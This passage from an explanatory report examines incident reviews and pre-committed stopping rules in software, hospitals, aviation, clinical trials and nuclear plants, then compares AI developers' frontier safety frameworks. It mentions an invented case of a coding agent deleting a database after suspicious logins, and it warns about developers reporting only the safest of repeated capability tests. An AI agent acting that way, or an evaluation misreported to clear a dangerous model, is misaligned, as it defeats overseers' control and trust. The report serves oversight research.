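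The instruction to investigate monitoring doesn't define when the job is done, so an engineer could stop after an afternoon or a year. The rewritten item is complete when the alert exists. In the last example (a schema is the description of how a database is organised), the better version also has software check every change, so safety no longer depends on each engineer remembering to check before every update.

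Even a well-worded action item can fall short of being a trigger, as the coding agent's developer found with its own alert. A reviewer who writes "add an alert" should therefore also state who must respond, how fast, and what happens if they do not.

Lunney and colleagues also warn against designing alerts too closely around the last failure, since failures seldom recur in exactly the same way. They recommend watching for symptoms that users would notice, and reading the reviews of similar incidents before choosing a remedy.

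Lunney and colleagues conclude from the thousands of reviews Google has held that the most common shortcoming is a lack of follow-up. High-priority follow-up items close faster on average, but among those still open, high-priority (P1) items are almost as old as lower-priority (P3) ones. A high priority seems to help at first but stop helping once an item has been neglected, which is an argument for setting a deadline with a consequence for missing it.

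### What Google's reviews show in aggregate

Google's engineers record causes in a standard template, so the company can count them across reviews. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers a sample of thousands of reviews from 2010 to 2017. New software releases triggered 37% of outages and configuration changes triggered 31%. Changes in user behaviour came next at 9%, and hardware accounted for 2%. The largest categories of underlying causes were software faults (41.35%), failures in the development process (20.23%), complex system behaviour (16.90%), poor deployment planning (6.74%) and network failures (2.75%).

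About two-thirds of outages began when Google itself changed something, a pattern no single review could have established. Because a company chooses when to make such changes, the hours around a release are a good time to apply a rule that halts or reverses the release.

The figures for underlying causes are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. In slides for a conference of reliability engineers, Lueder (2015) listed difficulties in classifying causes: how deep to look for a cause, whether the categories match, and what to do with "human errors". One team may attribute an outage to faulty code and another to the process that let the code through.

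### What hospital reviews recommend

Hospitals call their incident reviews root cause analyses. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required them after the most serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. These reviews follow a common form, which has let researchers collect hundreds of them and grade their recommendations.

Most studies of hospital incident reviews use the action hierarchy, a scale that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001 from an older scheme for protecting workers. It ranks remedies higher the less they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Stronger actions change the equipment, the building or the process, for example by fitting tubes that cannot physically connect to the wrong device. Intermediate actions, such as checklists, extra staff and software warnings about drug interactions,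 support memory or reduce the load on it. Weaker actions include training, new policies, warning labels and simple double checks. The National Patient Safety Foundation says weaker actions are often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone, and asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action in every review.

A trigger can be weak or strong on this scale, depending on its default action. A memorandum requiring the head of infrastructure security to suspend an agent after two bad logins is a new policy, which counts as weak. If the access system suspends the agent automatically when she has not decided in time, the rule contains an engineering control, which counts as strong.

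Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, in *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), examined all 302 reviews that a 750-bed American teaching hospital conducted between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 reviews proposed any remedy, and these contained 499 proposals (the paper's abstract gives 731, but its percentages are based on 499). Kellogg and colleagues sorted the proposals by type instead of grading them as strong, medium or weak. Training made up 20.0%, process changes 19.6%, and "policy reinforcement" (reminding staff of an existing rule) 15.2%. Changes to the physical environment or to computer systems together made up less than 10%.

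One of the reviews concerned a surgical sponge left inside a patient. The reviewers concluded that the hospital's sponge-counting policy was effective as written, attributed the event to human error, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at two staff meetings. That remedy comes close to a resolution to take warnings more seriously. The hospital reviewed 25 cases of objects left inside patients over the eight years, and such cases kept occurring throughout. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality of the remedies, which is plausible, but they did not compare the hospital with one that chose better remedies.

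Researchers in Australia and Hong Kong did apply the hierarchy. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, 2018) graded every review of the most serious category of event in Victoria's public health services from 2010 to 2015. Kwok, Mah and Pang (*Our first review*, 2020) did the same for two years of reports from Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (*Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, 2023) combined eleven studies, including these two and the American one.

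| Study | Reviews | Recommendations | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 227 | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 214 | 760 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Lea and colleagues | 2,818 | 3,262 that fitted the scale | 7% | 28% | 65% |

In Victoria, 72% of the reviews contained no strong recommendation. In Hong Kong, training and education accounted for 61% of recommendations. Kwok and colleagues suggest this was partly because the hospital authority had last run central training in how to conduct these reviews in 2009, so most panel members had never learned to look beyond staff behaviour.

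The gap between Victoria and Hong Kong is partly real and partly a result of how recommendations were graded. The version of the scale these researchers used rates improving an existing policy as medium and writing a new one as weak, though a nurse on a busy ward may be just as likely to ignore either. A more basic problem is that the grades reflect the expected effectiveness of what reviewers proposed, not how many patients were harmed afterwards. Lea and colleagues found minimal empirical evidence for such hierarchies in healthcare, although it is reasonable to expect a tube that cannot be misconnected to prevent more errors than a lecture about tubes.

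Lea and colleagues also set aside 656 recommendations, 14% of the total, as too vague to classify. Of these, 280 came from a single Brazilian hospital and read "provide counseling", so the 14% figure is weaker evidence about hospitals in general than it seems. The finding most relevant to AI developers is that none of the eleven studies reported fully on whether incidents recurred, even though preventing recurrence was the most common reason given for holding reviews. Lea and colleagues found no evidence in the studies that reviews make care safer.

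### How many recommendations anyone carries out

A strong recommendation achieves nothing unless it is carried out. In *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014) followed up 254 recommendations from 55 reviews that a Swedish university hospital had completed between 2008 and 2010. In 2012 they asked the managers who had commissioned the reviews, or those managers' successors, whether the recommendations had been carried out. The hospital had acted on 45% of them and had not acted on 33%, and it was unclear whether it had acted on the remaining 22%.

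Staff changes explained much of this. The hospital had replaced its chief medical officer, who had commissioned 29 of the reviews, and the successor had looked at three of them. New heads of department had looked at 6 of the 41 reviews that concerned them. The researchers found no proper system anywhere in the hospital for recording what staff had done about a recommendation. One manager said that following up would be a part-time job.

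The hours a team spent on its review, which ranged from 12 to 150, made no evident difference. Wrigstad and colleagues conclude that recommendations succeed when they are close in space and time to the manager responsible. Their data support closeness in time better than closeness in space. Managers had acted on 47% of the recommendations they could carry out within their own department and 42% of those that needed another part of the hospital, a small difference. Only recommendations addressed to outsiders, such as drug companies or politicians, clearly failed, with one success in seven.

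Lunney and colleagues at Google write that leaving an action item without an owner is the surest way to prevent its completion. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* describes a hospital that tried to copy the British practice of having clinical teams review each bloodstream infection with the resistant bacterium MRSA. The clinicians did not take responsibility for the reviews, which took place only after the infection control team began running them.

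Nobody assigned owners at random in any of these cases, and managers may give owners to the tasks that are easiest to finish. Still, the Swedish results suggest that for a duty to survive a resignation, it should belong to a role instead of a person, and the new holder of the role also has to receive a list of the rules that come with it. The chief medical officer's duty was attached to a role and lapsed anyway.

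### What debriefs achieve

The evidence is much better for debriefs, structured conversations in which people review a task they have just done. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples, with about 2,100 participants, found that debriefs improved performance by roughly 25% (d = 0.67) compared with control groups. The effect was similar for teams and individuals, and in simulated and real settings. Keiser and Arthur's 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies found an effect of d = 0.79 across performance and several other training outcomes.

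These effects are large for a practice that takes so little effort, but the studies mostly measured how well participants did when they or their team next performed a similar task. An incident review has to change what happens when other people, perhaps years later, meet a rare failure. A surgical team that talks over its last operation may do the next one better without anyone writing a rule, but an engineer who joins a company after a review can't benefit in the same way, because they weren't part of the discussion.

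### The objection from resilience engineering

Debriefs work through conversation, and some safety researchers think software companies have missed this. Resilience engineering is a school of thought about how people keep complex systems running despite constant small faults. Its best-known thinkers on incident reviews include John Allspaw, who helped spread blameless reviews in the software industry; Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist; and Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents.

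Their first complaint is about root causes. Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that a serious accident needs several contributing faults, none of which is enough alone. If so, calling one of them the root is a choice, and people usually choose the fault that is nearest in time or easiest to fix. Dekker holds that investigators construct causes more than they find them. In the invented case, the events don't single out a root cause. The database would have survived if the agent had lacked the credential, if the software had raised fewer false alarms, or if an engineer had investigated one alert.

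They also complain that action items crowd out learning. When managers count the items a team opens and closes, engineers have reason to propose small tasks they can finish, hurry past whatever puzzled them, and write the review just to file it. Allspaw recommends that a group work out how the incident looked to the people involved before it discusses remedies.

Defenders of the usual practice have conceded much of this. The National Patient Safety Foundation calls the term "root cause analysis" misleading because it implies a single cause. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails and "fixing what broke" offers no guidance. Google's incentives also show the danger of counting closed action items. Twice a year it rewards the engineers who close the most, and Lunney and colleagues encourage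 owners to close items that nobody will ever have time for. That is sensible, but it means that a closed item may be one that an engineer abandoned.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Forget Brexit Brits Bash the RCA* (2016) summarises a critique by Peerally and colleagues, who observe that hospital reviewers sometimes omit a cause when its solution looks too difficult, and play down areas where they might offend someone. Staff also evidently learn a good deal that is not recorded in the action items. In 19 of the 50 Swedish reviews that managers discussed, the event had led staff to make changes that the report did not recommend. One manager dismissed a report as off target and said senior colleagues had drawn their own conclusion and moved on.

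But learning held only in people's heads is lost when they leave. Within about four years at the Swedish hospital, most of the managers in charge had never looked at the reviews their predecessors commissioned. If a company's engineers discussed the deleted database in depth but wrote nothing binding, the company would depend on those same engineers being on duty the next time.

The objection is weaker against triggers than against root cause analysis, because a trigger does not depend on any claim about the root cause. The rule about credentials is worth having if logins of that kind tend to come before harm and the access system can suspend the agent in time, whether the deeper problem is the false alarms, the permission system or the pace of work. The objection does still rule out treating the trigger as the whole lesson. Reviewers who follow Allspaw's order, understanding the incident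 before choosing remedies, are also more likely to notice what the rule would miss.

### Blameless reviews and named owners

A blameless review holds nobody personally at fault for a failure. The National Patient Safety Foundation wants one individual, never a committee, to be responsible for each follow-up action, with a date and the authority to carry it out, because people can easily neglect a duty they share. An organisation that does both seems to excuse named people for the failure and hold named people responsible for the follow-up in the same document.

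A review can avoid blaming people for what they did and still name the person who will have to make a future decision. Naming the engineer who closed the sixth alert would add nothing to the review, because she had no rule to follow. There is now a rule, and it can work only if everyone knows that the head of infrastructure security decides.

The distinction is harder to maintain when an owner fails to act. Suppose the new rule fires, the head of infrastructure security does nothing for four hours, and the access system automatically suspends the agent. By the next morning, her inaction is also a past event that somebody has to review.

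Much depends on why she did nothing. If the message never reached her, or arrived among forty others, the arrangements were at fault, and the remedy is a better channel or a deputy. If she had read the entries and was still trying to rule out a logging error, reviewers should judge her by what the log showed at the time. But if she knew the condition was met and let the hours pass because she wanted a product launch to go ahead, the assumption of good faith does not apply.

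For such a case, the National Patient Safety Foundation tells hospitals to define blameworthy acts in advance, typically crimes, abuse of patients, work under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and deliberately unsafe conduct. A review team that finds one refers it to whoever commissioned the review, and a separate process deals with the person. The team's findings must never be used to punish anyone, because staff who even suspected this could be less candid in later reviews.

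The distinction between looking back and looking forward therefore holds only if the body that studies the failure is also separate from the body that judges the person. The boundary between these two bodies is easy to misplace. Kwok and colleagues found that 30% of the causes in the Hong Kong reports concerned staff not following a policy or guideline. Many reports called this a violation, a term for deliberate breaches, when the staff member had only forgotten a step or been unaware of the situation. If a developer sends every missed deadline to the personnel department, soon nobody will want to be a decision owner. A better test for referral is whether there is evidence that the owner knew and chose not to act.

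Most lapses call for a milder response than forgiveness or discipline. *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from ASHRM, an American society of hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the review team's last one, at which incomplete items go to someone more senior. It also recommends an audit to confirm that staff have kept to the changes for 12 to 18 months. An owner who has missed three deadlines can lose the role without being blamed, since she may have too much to do. Because the default action has already taken the agent offline, the company can ask her why she did not decide, and it does not have to make an example of her to stay safe.

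These arrangements work least well for an organisation's top leaders. The National Patient Safety Foundation says that only top leadership can accept a risk on the organisation's behalf, and asks leaders who reject a recommended action to explain why in writing. It also keeps managers off review teams that include their own subordinates, because people censor themselves in front of their boss. If the decision owner is a chief executive who lets a trigger lapse, every employee on the review team is a subordinate, so the request for written reasons has to come from the board or from outside the company.

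## How triggers set in advance fare in aviation, clinical trials and nuclear plants

Stopping costs money in aviation, drug testing and nuclear power. A pilot who abandons a landing burns fuel and delays passengers, a company that ends a trial may lose a product, and an idle reactor sells no electricity. All three industries have written rules about when to stop, and their records give some evidence of whether people follow them. Airline pilots land anyway in about 97% of cases where the rules require them to abandon the landing.

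### Unstable approaches

In a go-around, the crew breaks off a landing, climbs away and tries again. Airlines require one when an aircraft is low and not yet under steady control. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, reprint the criteria for a stable approach that the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, recommended in 2000. The main ones are:

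| Element | Limit |
|---|---|
| Height by which the approach must be stable | 1,000 feet above the airport when flying by instruments, 500 feet in clear conditions |
| Flight path | On the correct path, with only small corrections |
| Speed | Between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it |
| Rate of descent | No more than 1,000 feet per minute |
| Configuration | Wheels and flaps set for landing |
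| Engine power | Right for the configuration, and above the minimum for an approach |
| Checks | All briefings and checklists complete |

If the approach fails any of these tests below the stated height, the crew must go around immediately. The rule is a nearly complete trigger, with numerical thresholds, an action, a deadline and someone in the cockpit responsible for acting. Its weakness is that the aircraft lands by default if nobody speaks up.

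Between 3.5% and 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews continue to a landing in 95% to 97% of those, although the rule requires a go-around. Of every 1,000 approaches, about 40 are unstable, and one or two of those end in a go-around. Organisations that track the figure said off the record that it had stayed in this range for years. A couple of airlines reported compliance close to 100%, so pilots can follow the rule.

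Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around (abandoning a landing and climbing away) could prevent about half of all accidents. That figure is probably too high because it depends on analysts who already knew that each flight had ended badly. Blajev and Curtis themselves call such studies somewhat subjective. A rule that requires pilots to go around when an approach is unstable also does not cover many accidents, since about half of the landings in which an aircraft ran off the runway followed a stable approach and went wrong only at the end.

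### Why pilots land anyway

To find out why, a consultancy called the Presage Group surveyed 2,340 pilots online. It asked them to describe an unstable approach that they had either continued to a landing or abandoned. The survey randomly assigned pilots who had done both in the past five years to describe one or the other, so differences between these two groups should reflect the situation more than the type of pilot.

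Pilots who landed from an unstable approach saw much less risk in the instability, rating it 2.36 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.20 among those who went around. They reported little company pressure to land (1.25 out of 4), almost the same as the other group. Many thought the criteria were unrealistic. Pilots generally felt they needed to be on the right path by about 800 feet but could still correct their speed and descent at around 500.

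The pilots were recalling events that were on average about three years old, and those who landed safely may remember less danger than they felt. But their complaint about the criteria has some merit. Most of the landings they described were normal, and crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. A rule that requires go-arounds from harmless approaches can therefore add risk as well as cost.

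Conversation in the cockpit made a large difference. Of the pilots who went around, 56% recalled someone urging the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. Blajev and Curtis write that in most crews that landed, nobody decided to continue and "it just happened". "Most" may be too strong, since at least half of the pilots who recalled such a landing said they had decided to continue, but a crew that says nothing still lands by default.

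Airline managers were no more attentive. Of the 128 in the study, 53 gave a compliance rate that they said came from company flight data. Of those, 39 gave a rate of 10% or higher, which was probably wrong in nearly all cases. Many monitoring programmes report an approach only if it breaks more than one criterion, although most airlines' policies require a go-around after a single breach. Pilots could reasonably infer that their managers did not care about single breaches.

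### What the go-around study recommends

Blajev and Curtis want airlines to replace their go-around criteria with ones that pilots will accept. Their proposal, which still needed trials in 2017, has checks at 1,000, 500 and 300 feet and leaves the decision to go around until 300 feet. An airline could also let a crew relax a limit in safe conditions, for example by touching down farther along a long, dry runway. The crew would have to agree on the change before starting the descent, under a written policy, to prevent improvised exceptions late in the approach.

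Blajev and Curtis also recommend that, on every approach, the pilot who does not make the decision should announce whether the aircraft is stable. If it is not, that pilot should repeat the warning every 100 feet or so and finally call "go around". Reporting a fact is easier for a junior officer than challenging a captain's judgment. Blajev and Curtis give priority to automatic alerts, which may be the most effective remedy because they do not depend on anyone's courage or attention.

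They recommend that airlines adopt no-fault go-around policies and follow up every unstable landing without punishment. Such policies may help airlines collect honest reports, but fear of punishment explains little of why pilots land from 97% of unstable approaches. Only 3 to 7% of pilots said their company reprimanded people for going around, while 43 to 50% said it reprimanded people for landing from an unstable approach. Pilots who landed were about as likely to expect that reprimand as those who went around, so the threat of it does not seem to have had much effect either.

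Finally, airlines should measure their compliance rate, set a target and tell pilots the result. An airline that doesn't know its rate cannot tell whether any of the other remedies has worked.

### Challenger and the repeated waiver

Each unstable approach that ends in an ordinary landing makes the next one seem safer. Blajev and Curtis call this the "normalization of deviance", a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

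The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Cold had stiffened the rubber rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The designers had assumed that gas would never damage these rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and after several later ones.

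In 1985, after unusually serious damage to a booster, the NASA manager responsible for the boosters imposed a launch constraint, a formal rule that the shuttle could not fly until engineers had resolved the problem or someone had waived the rule. He waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior managers who approved the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

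On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. The forecast was below freezing. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's staff mostly followed their procedures, rejecting the common reading that managers under pressure knowingly broke the safety rules. In her account, staff examined the damage after each flight, found a technical reason to consider it acceptable, and recorded that conclusion. The accepted damage then became the standard against which they judged the next flight. The engineers had taken part in those reviews, so when they proposed a temperature limit on the evening before the launch,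 they seemed to be contradicting their own earlier findings with little data.

Vaughan's account is more troubling than a story about bad managers because it means that an organisation of conscientious people could repeat the mistake. The managers were still responsible, since they assumed the launch would go ahead unless the engineers proved it was unsafe. If NASA had adopted a limit a year earlier, when no launch depended on it, the managers would have found it harder to dismiss.

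The launch constraint had a sound default action and a manager responsible for it, but that manager could both impose and waive it, and he could waive it any number of times without telling his superiors. If the second waiver had required a superior's signature, senior managers would have learned of the problem months before the accident.

### Why clinical trials fix their stopping rules in advance

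A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with those who do not. Researchers often look at the results before the trial ends, because it would be wrong to keep giving people the worse option once the answer is clear. But the more often they look, the more likely they are to mistake a chance difference for a real one.

By convention, researchers declare an effect if a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise less than 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. If they analyse the data once, a useless treatment has a 5% chance of seeming to work or to do harm. If they ran two analyses on separate sets of patients, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Successive analyses of one trial share much of their data, so the risk rises more slowly. *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington course slides, gives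 8.3% for two equally spaced analyses, 14.2% for five and 19.3% for ten. With no limit on the number of analyses, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

Researchers who choose when to stop a trial after seeing the data can stop at a moment when the results look good by chance. The statistician Klim McPherson explained this problem to doctors in 1974. According to Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article*, he advised researchers to state in the protocol, the plan they write before the trial begins, how many times they will examine the data and when.

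The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the total risk stays at 5%. Statisticians measure the evidence with a z-score, the observed difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). For a single look, the threshold is 1.96. Under the method Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, the threshold at look *i* is *a*/√*i*, where *a* depends on the planned number of looks and is 4.562 for five.

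| Look | Share of data collected | z-score needed to stop | Equivalent two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.562 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.226 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.634 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.281 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.040 | 0.041 |

The first threshold is very high because early results come from few patients, and staff may still be learning the protocol. The last is close to 1.96, so having looked earlier makes the final test only slightly harder to pass. Stuart Pocock's rival method uses 2.413 at all five looks. Its final threshold is so high that a trial needs more patients, and Pocock himself advises against the method.

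One trial tested whether the drug AZT stops mothers from passing HIV to their babies. After 363 of a planned 636 births, 13 babies in the AZT group had the virus, compared with 40 in the placebo group. With 57% of the trial's data collected, the z-score was 4.03, well above the table's thresholds of 3.226 at 40% and 2.634 at 60%, so the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers stopped enrolling women in 1994.

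Interim looks at trial data rarely happen on schedule. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets therefore proposed fixing the rate at which a trial uses up its 5% risk of a false positive, instead of fixing the dates. In the University of Washington example, researchers expect 200 deaths and happen to look after 58, 110 and 200, which gives thresholds of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. The researchers can change when they look, but they can't move the threshold in their favour because the rate fixed in advance determines it.

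### What a data monitoring board may decide

In a clinical trial, a data monitoring board usually sees the interim results instead of the people running the trial. The board typically has three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, who meet once or twice a year. CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees* (2025) describes the board's work as checking safety, effectiveness and the integrity of the trial, and weighing benefits against risks.

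The board can recommend that a trial continue, change or stop, but cannot stop one itself. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* (2024) notes that draft guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, leaves the final decision to terminate to the sponsor, usually a drug company. The draft also recommends that sponsors tell the FDA about every board recommendation that concerns the product's safety. According to the University of Washington slides, sponsors almost always accept the board's advice. A sponsor that rejected a warning and later asked the FDA to approve the drug would have to explain why it rejected the warning.

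Boards that monitor clinical trials use judgment when applying stopping thresholds. Crossing a threshold can oblige a board to respond while leaving it some choice of response. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* describes a hormone therapy trial in which a worrying early trend appeared among the treated women. The board voted to continue, and the trend later reversed. Blood clots, another outcome that the trial tracked, then crossed the stopping threshold. Instead of recommending that the trial stop, the board advised the researchers to warn all participants, change the protocol to reduce the risk and publish the clot data.

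Some thresholds are openly advisory. The protocol for a Kenyan malaria trial, *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent*, sets a futility limit, the point at which the product looks unlikely to prove effective. If the results cross it halfway through, the study may stop, but it may also continue for other reasons. Continuing cannot raise the risk of a false positive above the planned level, because the statisticians allowed for this possibility when they calculated that risk.

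In practice, many clinical trials do not specify or disclose their stopping rules. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that 58% of 52 trials stopped for futility had not formally specified any stopping rule or guideline. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* found that 35% of trials designed around interim analyses did not disclose their stopping rules. Some of those trials may have had a rule that the published article left out, but readers cannot check whether the researchers followed a rule they cannot see.

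### Limiting conditions in nuclear plants

In the United States, a nuclear plant's stopping rules are part of its operating licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues. The licence includes technical specifications, and these include limiting conditions for operation. NRC's *Certificate of Compliance No. 1014*, which covers casks for storing spent fuel and uses the same format, defines these conditions as the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires. Each condition comes with a list of ways it might not be met, with a required action and a completion time for each. The completion time runs from the moment the failure is discovered.

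The template for one common reactor design is NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2021). One of its entries concerns the emergency core cooling system, which floods the reactor with water if a pipe breaks. The system has two trains, or independent sets of pumps and valves, each able to do the job alone. The limiting condition is that both must work whenever the reactor is running or hot and ready to run. In simplified form, the entry reads:

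| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| One or more trains out of order, but the flow of one full train still available | Restore them | 72 hours |
| Repair not finished in time | Bring the reactor to hot standby, then to hot shutdown | 6 hours, then 12 hours in total |
| Less than the flow of one full train available | Apply the general shutdown rule | Immediately |

If the operators finish the repair after 60 hours, the obligation lapses. If they have not finished by 72 hours, the next row applies and they must start shutting down. When no remedy is listed, the general shutdown rule gives operators one hour to begin shutting down and requires hot standby within seven hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37.

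A plant with one broken train can still cool its reactor, so the rule applies even though the plant is probably safe. The NRC explains that the rule is meant to preserve the single failure criterion, the principle that no single fault should disable a safety system. Operators only have to establish that a train is out of order and for how long, not that an accident is likely. The Challenger engineers, by contrast, had to argue about what cold would do to a seal.

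Nuclear operators also find some rules too strict and press for changes. In 1987, the NRC acknowledged that a rule about changing a reactor's operating mode was too restrictive and that exceptions to it were inconsistent. It proposed rewriting the rule to state when it applied. In a draft, TSTF (2021), an industry task force on technical specifications, asked for more time in some circumstances before a shutdown must begin, so that operators could make repairs or ask the NRC for relief. The industry has also sought longer completion times based on calculations of risk. The NRC approved a version of that scheme but still raised concerns about it afterward, mostly over cases in which every train of a system had failed, according to TSTF correspondence.

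A plant that wants the longer times must apply to amend its licence. The industry may well get much of what it asks for, but a plant manager who has a broken pump and a financial reason to keep running cannot grant the extension. NRC inspectors work at each site, and operators must report any shutdown that the specifications require and any time they ran the plant in breach of them.

### What separates kept triggers from ignored ones

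| | Go-around | Shuttle launch constraint | Trial stopping threshold | Reactor limiting condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Clear, but pilots dispute the limits | Acceptable damage grew over time | One number, fixed beforehand | Equipment works or does not |
| Authority to stop | The crew | The manager who could also waive the rule | The sponsor, on the board's advice | The operators, who have a duty to stop |
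| If nobody decides | The aircraft lands | No launch | The trial continues | The deadline passes and shutdown becomes compulsory |
| Cost of stopping | Fuel and minutes | A delayed launch | Sometimes the whole product | Lost electricity sales |
| Outside enforcement | Little | None that prevented the waivers | The regulator reviews the drug | Inspectors and the licence |
| Record | About 3% compliance | Six waivers in a row | Sponsors almost always follow the board | Breaches reported to the regulator |

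Four cases cannot isolate the effect of any one feature, and the nuclear column has no compliance rate to compare with aviation's 3%. But precise limits and full authority to act are not enough to make people stop, since the go-around has both and people skip it most, even though it costs less than any other stop in the table. Cost matters, but so does what people stand to lose by carrying on, and a pilot who lands from an unstable approach usually loses nothing.

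The default action and outside enforcement seem to matter more. Reactor operators need permission to keep running after the deadline, while pilots continue unless someone speaks up. Even a good default fails when the person under pressure can waive it alone, as the launch constraint shows. Minimum targets worked without enforcement for the business students, but they had no launch date to meet and no previous waivers to defend.

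For AI developers, the lesson from aviation applies best to frequent alerts that are usually harmless. The engineers in the invented case closed six credential alerts without any visible consequence, much as pilots continue unstable approaches and land safely. Counting how often the rule fired and how often someone acted on it would have revealed the habit within a week. The main difference is that a crew at 1,000 feet has little more than a minute to act, while the head of infrastructure security has four hours and can check whether an alert is real. She therefore has less excuse for ignoring it, and the developer can set a stricter rule.

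The statistical methods used in clinical trials apply to capability tests, particularly repeated ones. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of looking safe on a test by luck. If a developer runs the test five times independently and reports only the safest-looking result, the chance of wrongly clearing the model is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Developers can avoid this by fixing the number of runs beforehand and reporting all of them. Statistics can't establish whether the test measures the dangerous ability, which is often the larger doubt.

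Limiting conditions suggest that a trigger can depend on the state of the safeguards, which an incident review could easily miss. A developer could require working monitoring software whenever its agents run, and suspend them if engineers cannot repair a fault within four hours. Nobody would need to prove that an agent had misbehaved. But AI developers have much less experience than reactor engineers, who have had decades to learn which equipment they need and what counts as a safe shutdown. Unlike a reactor's owner, a developer can also withdraw the rule on its own if the rule is voluntary.

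Deciding whether to release a model is more like deciding whether to launch Challenger than like shutting down a reactor. A date has been set, the experts have incomplete data, and earlier releases with similar faults may have gone well. Requiring proof of safety would have kept Challenger on the ground, because nobody could have shown that the joint would seal in that cold. It would also have stopped many shuttle flights that ended safely, and a developer whose rivals keep releasing models would find similar delays hard to accept.

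## What published frontier safety frameworks commit to

AI developers, unlike reactor owners, write their own stopping rules, and how much they commit to depends on the wording. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the document and would involve outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

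### A clause from each framework

Anthropic's clause applies once the company has, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to produce one. The duty ends if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead.

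OpenAI's clause applies at its highest capability threshold, called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that fit the danger.

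Google DeepMind (2025) calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. On 17 April 2026, the company added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, in some areas of risk. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches a tracked level prompts a proportionate assessment and mitigation process while the risk is significant but not yet critical.

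| Part | Anthropic: delay while in the lead | OpenAI: halt at Critical cyber capability | Google DeepMind: respond at a tracked level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Present: a highly capable model and no close rival | Present: a model attacks well-defended systems unaided | Present: a model reaches the level |
| Measure | Vague: "clear evidence" about rivals | Partly present: preset test scores, then overall judgement | Partly present: early-warning tests, then overall assessment |
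| Threshold | Partly present: numbers for the model, none for the lead | Vague: "many" systems | Vague: "significant" risk |
| Action | Vague: delay "as needed" | Present: halt development | Vague: "proportionate" mitigation |
| Decision owner | Elsewhere in the policy | Elsewhere in the framework | A company governance body |
| Deadline | Missing | Missing | Loose: before the risk is critical |
| Default action | Missing | Missing | None described |
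| Restart condition | Vague: a strong argument, or loss of the lead | Present but weak: standards specified | Does not apply, since nothing halts |

OpenAI's clause comes closest to a full trigger because its action is unmistakable. Its restart condition, read alone, would let work resume once OpenAI had written the standards down, even if no one had met them yet. Another part of the framework mostly fixes this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is still in development. But OpenAI does not quantify "sufficiently", and its own leadership decides when the safeguards are good enough.

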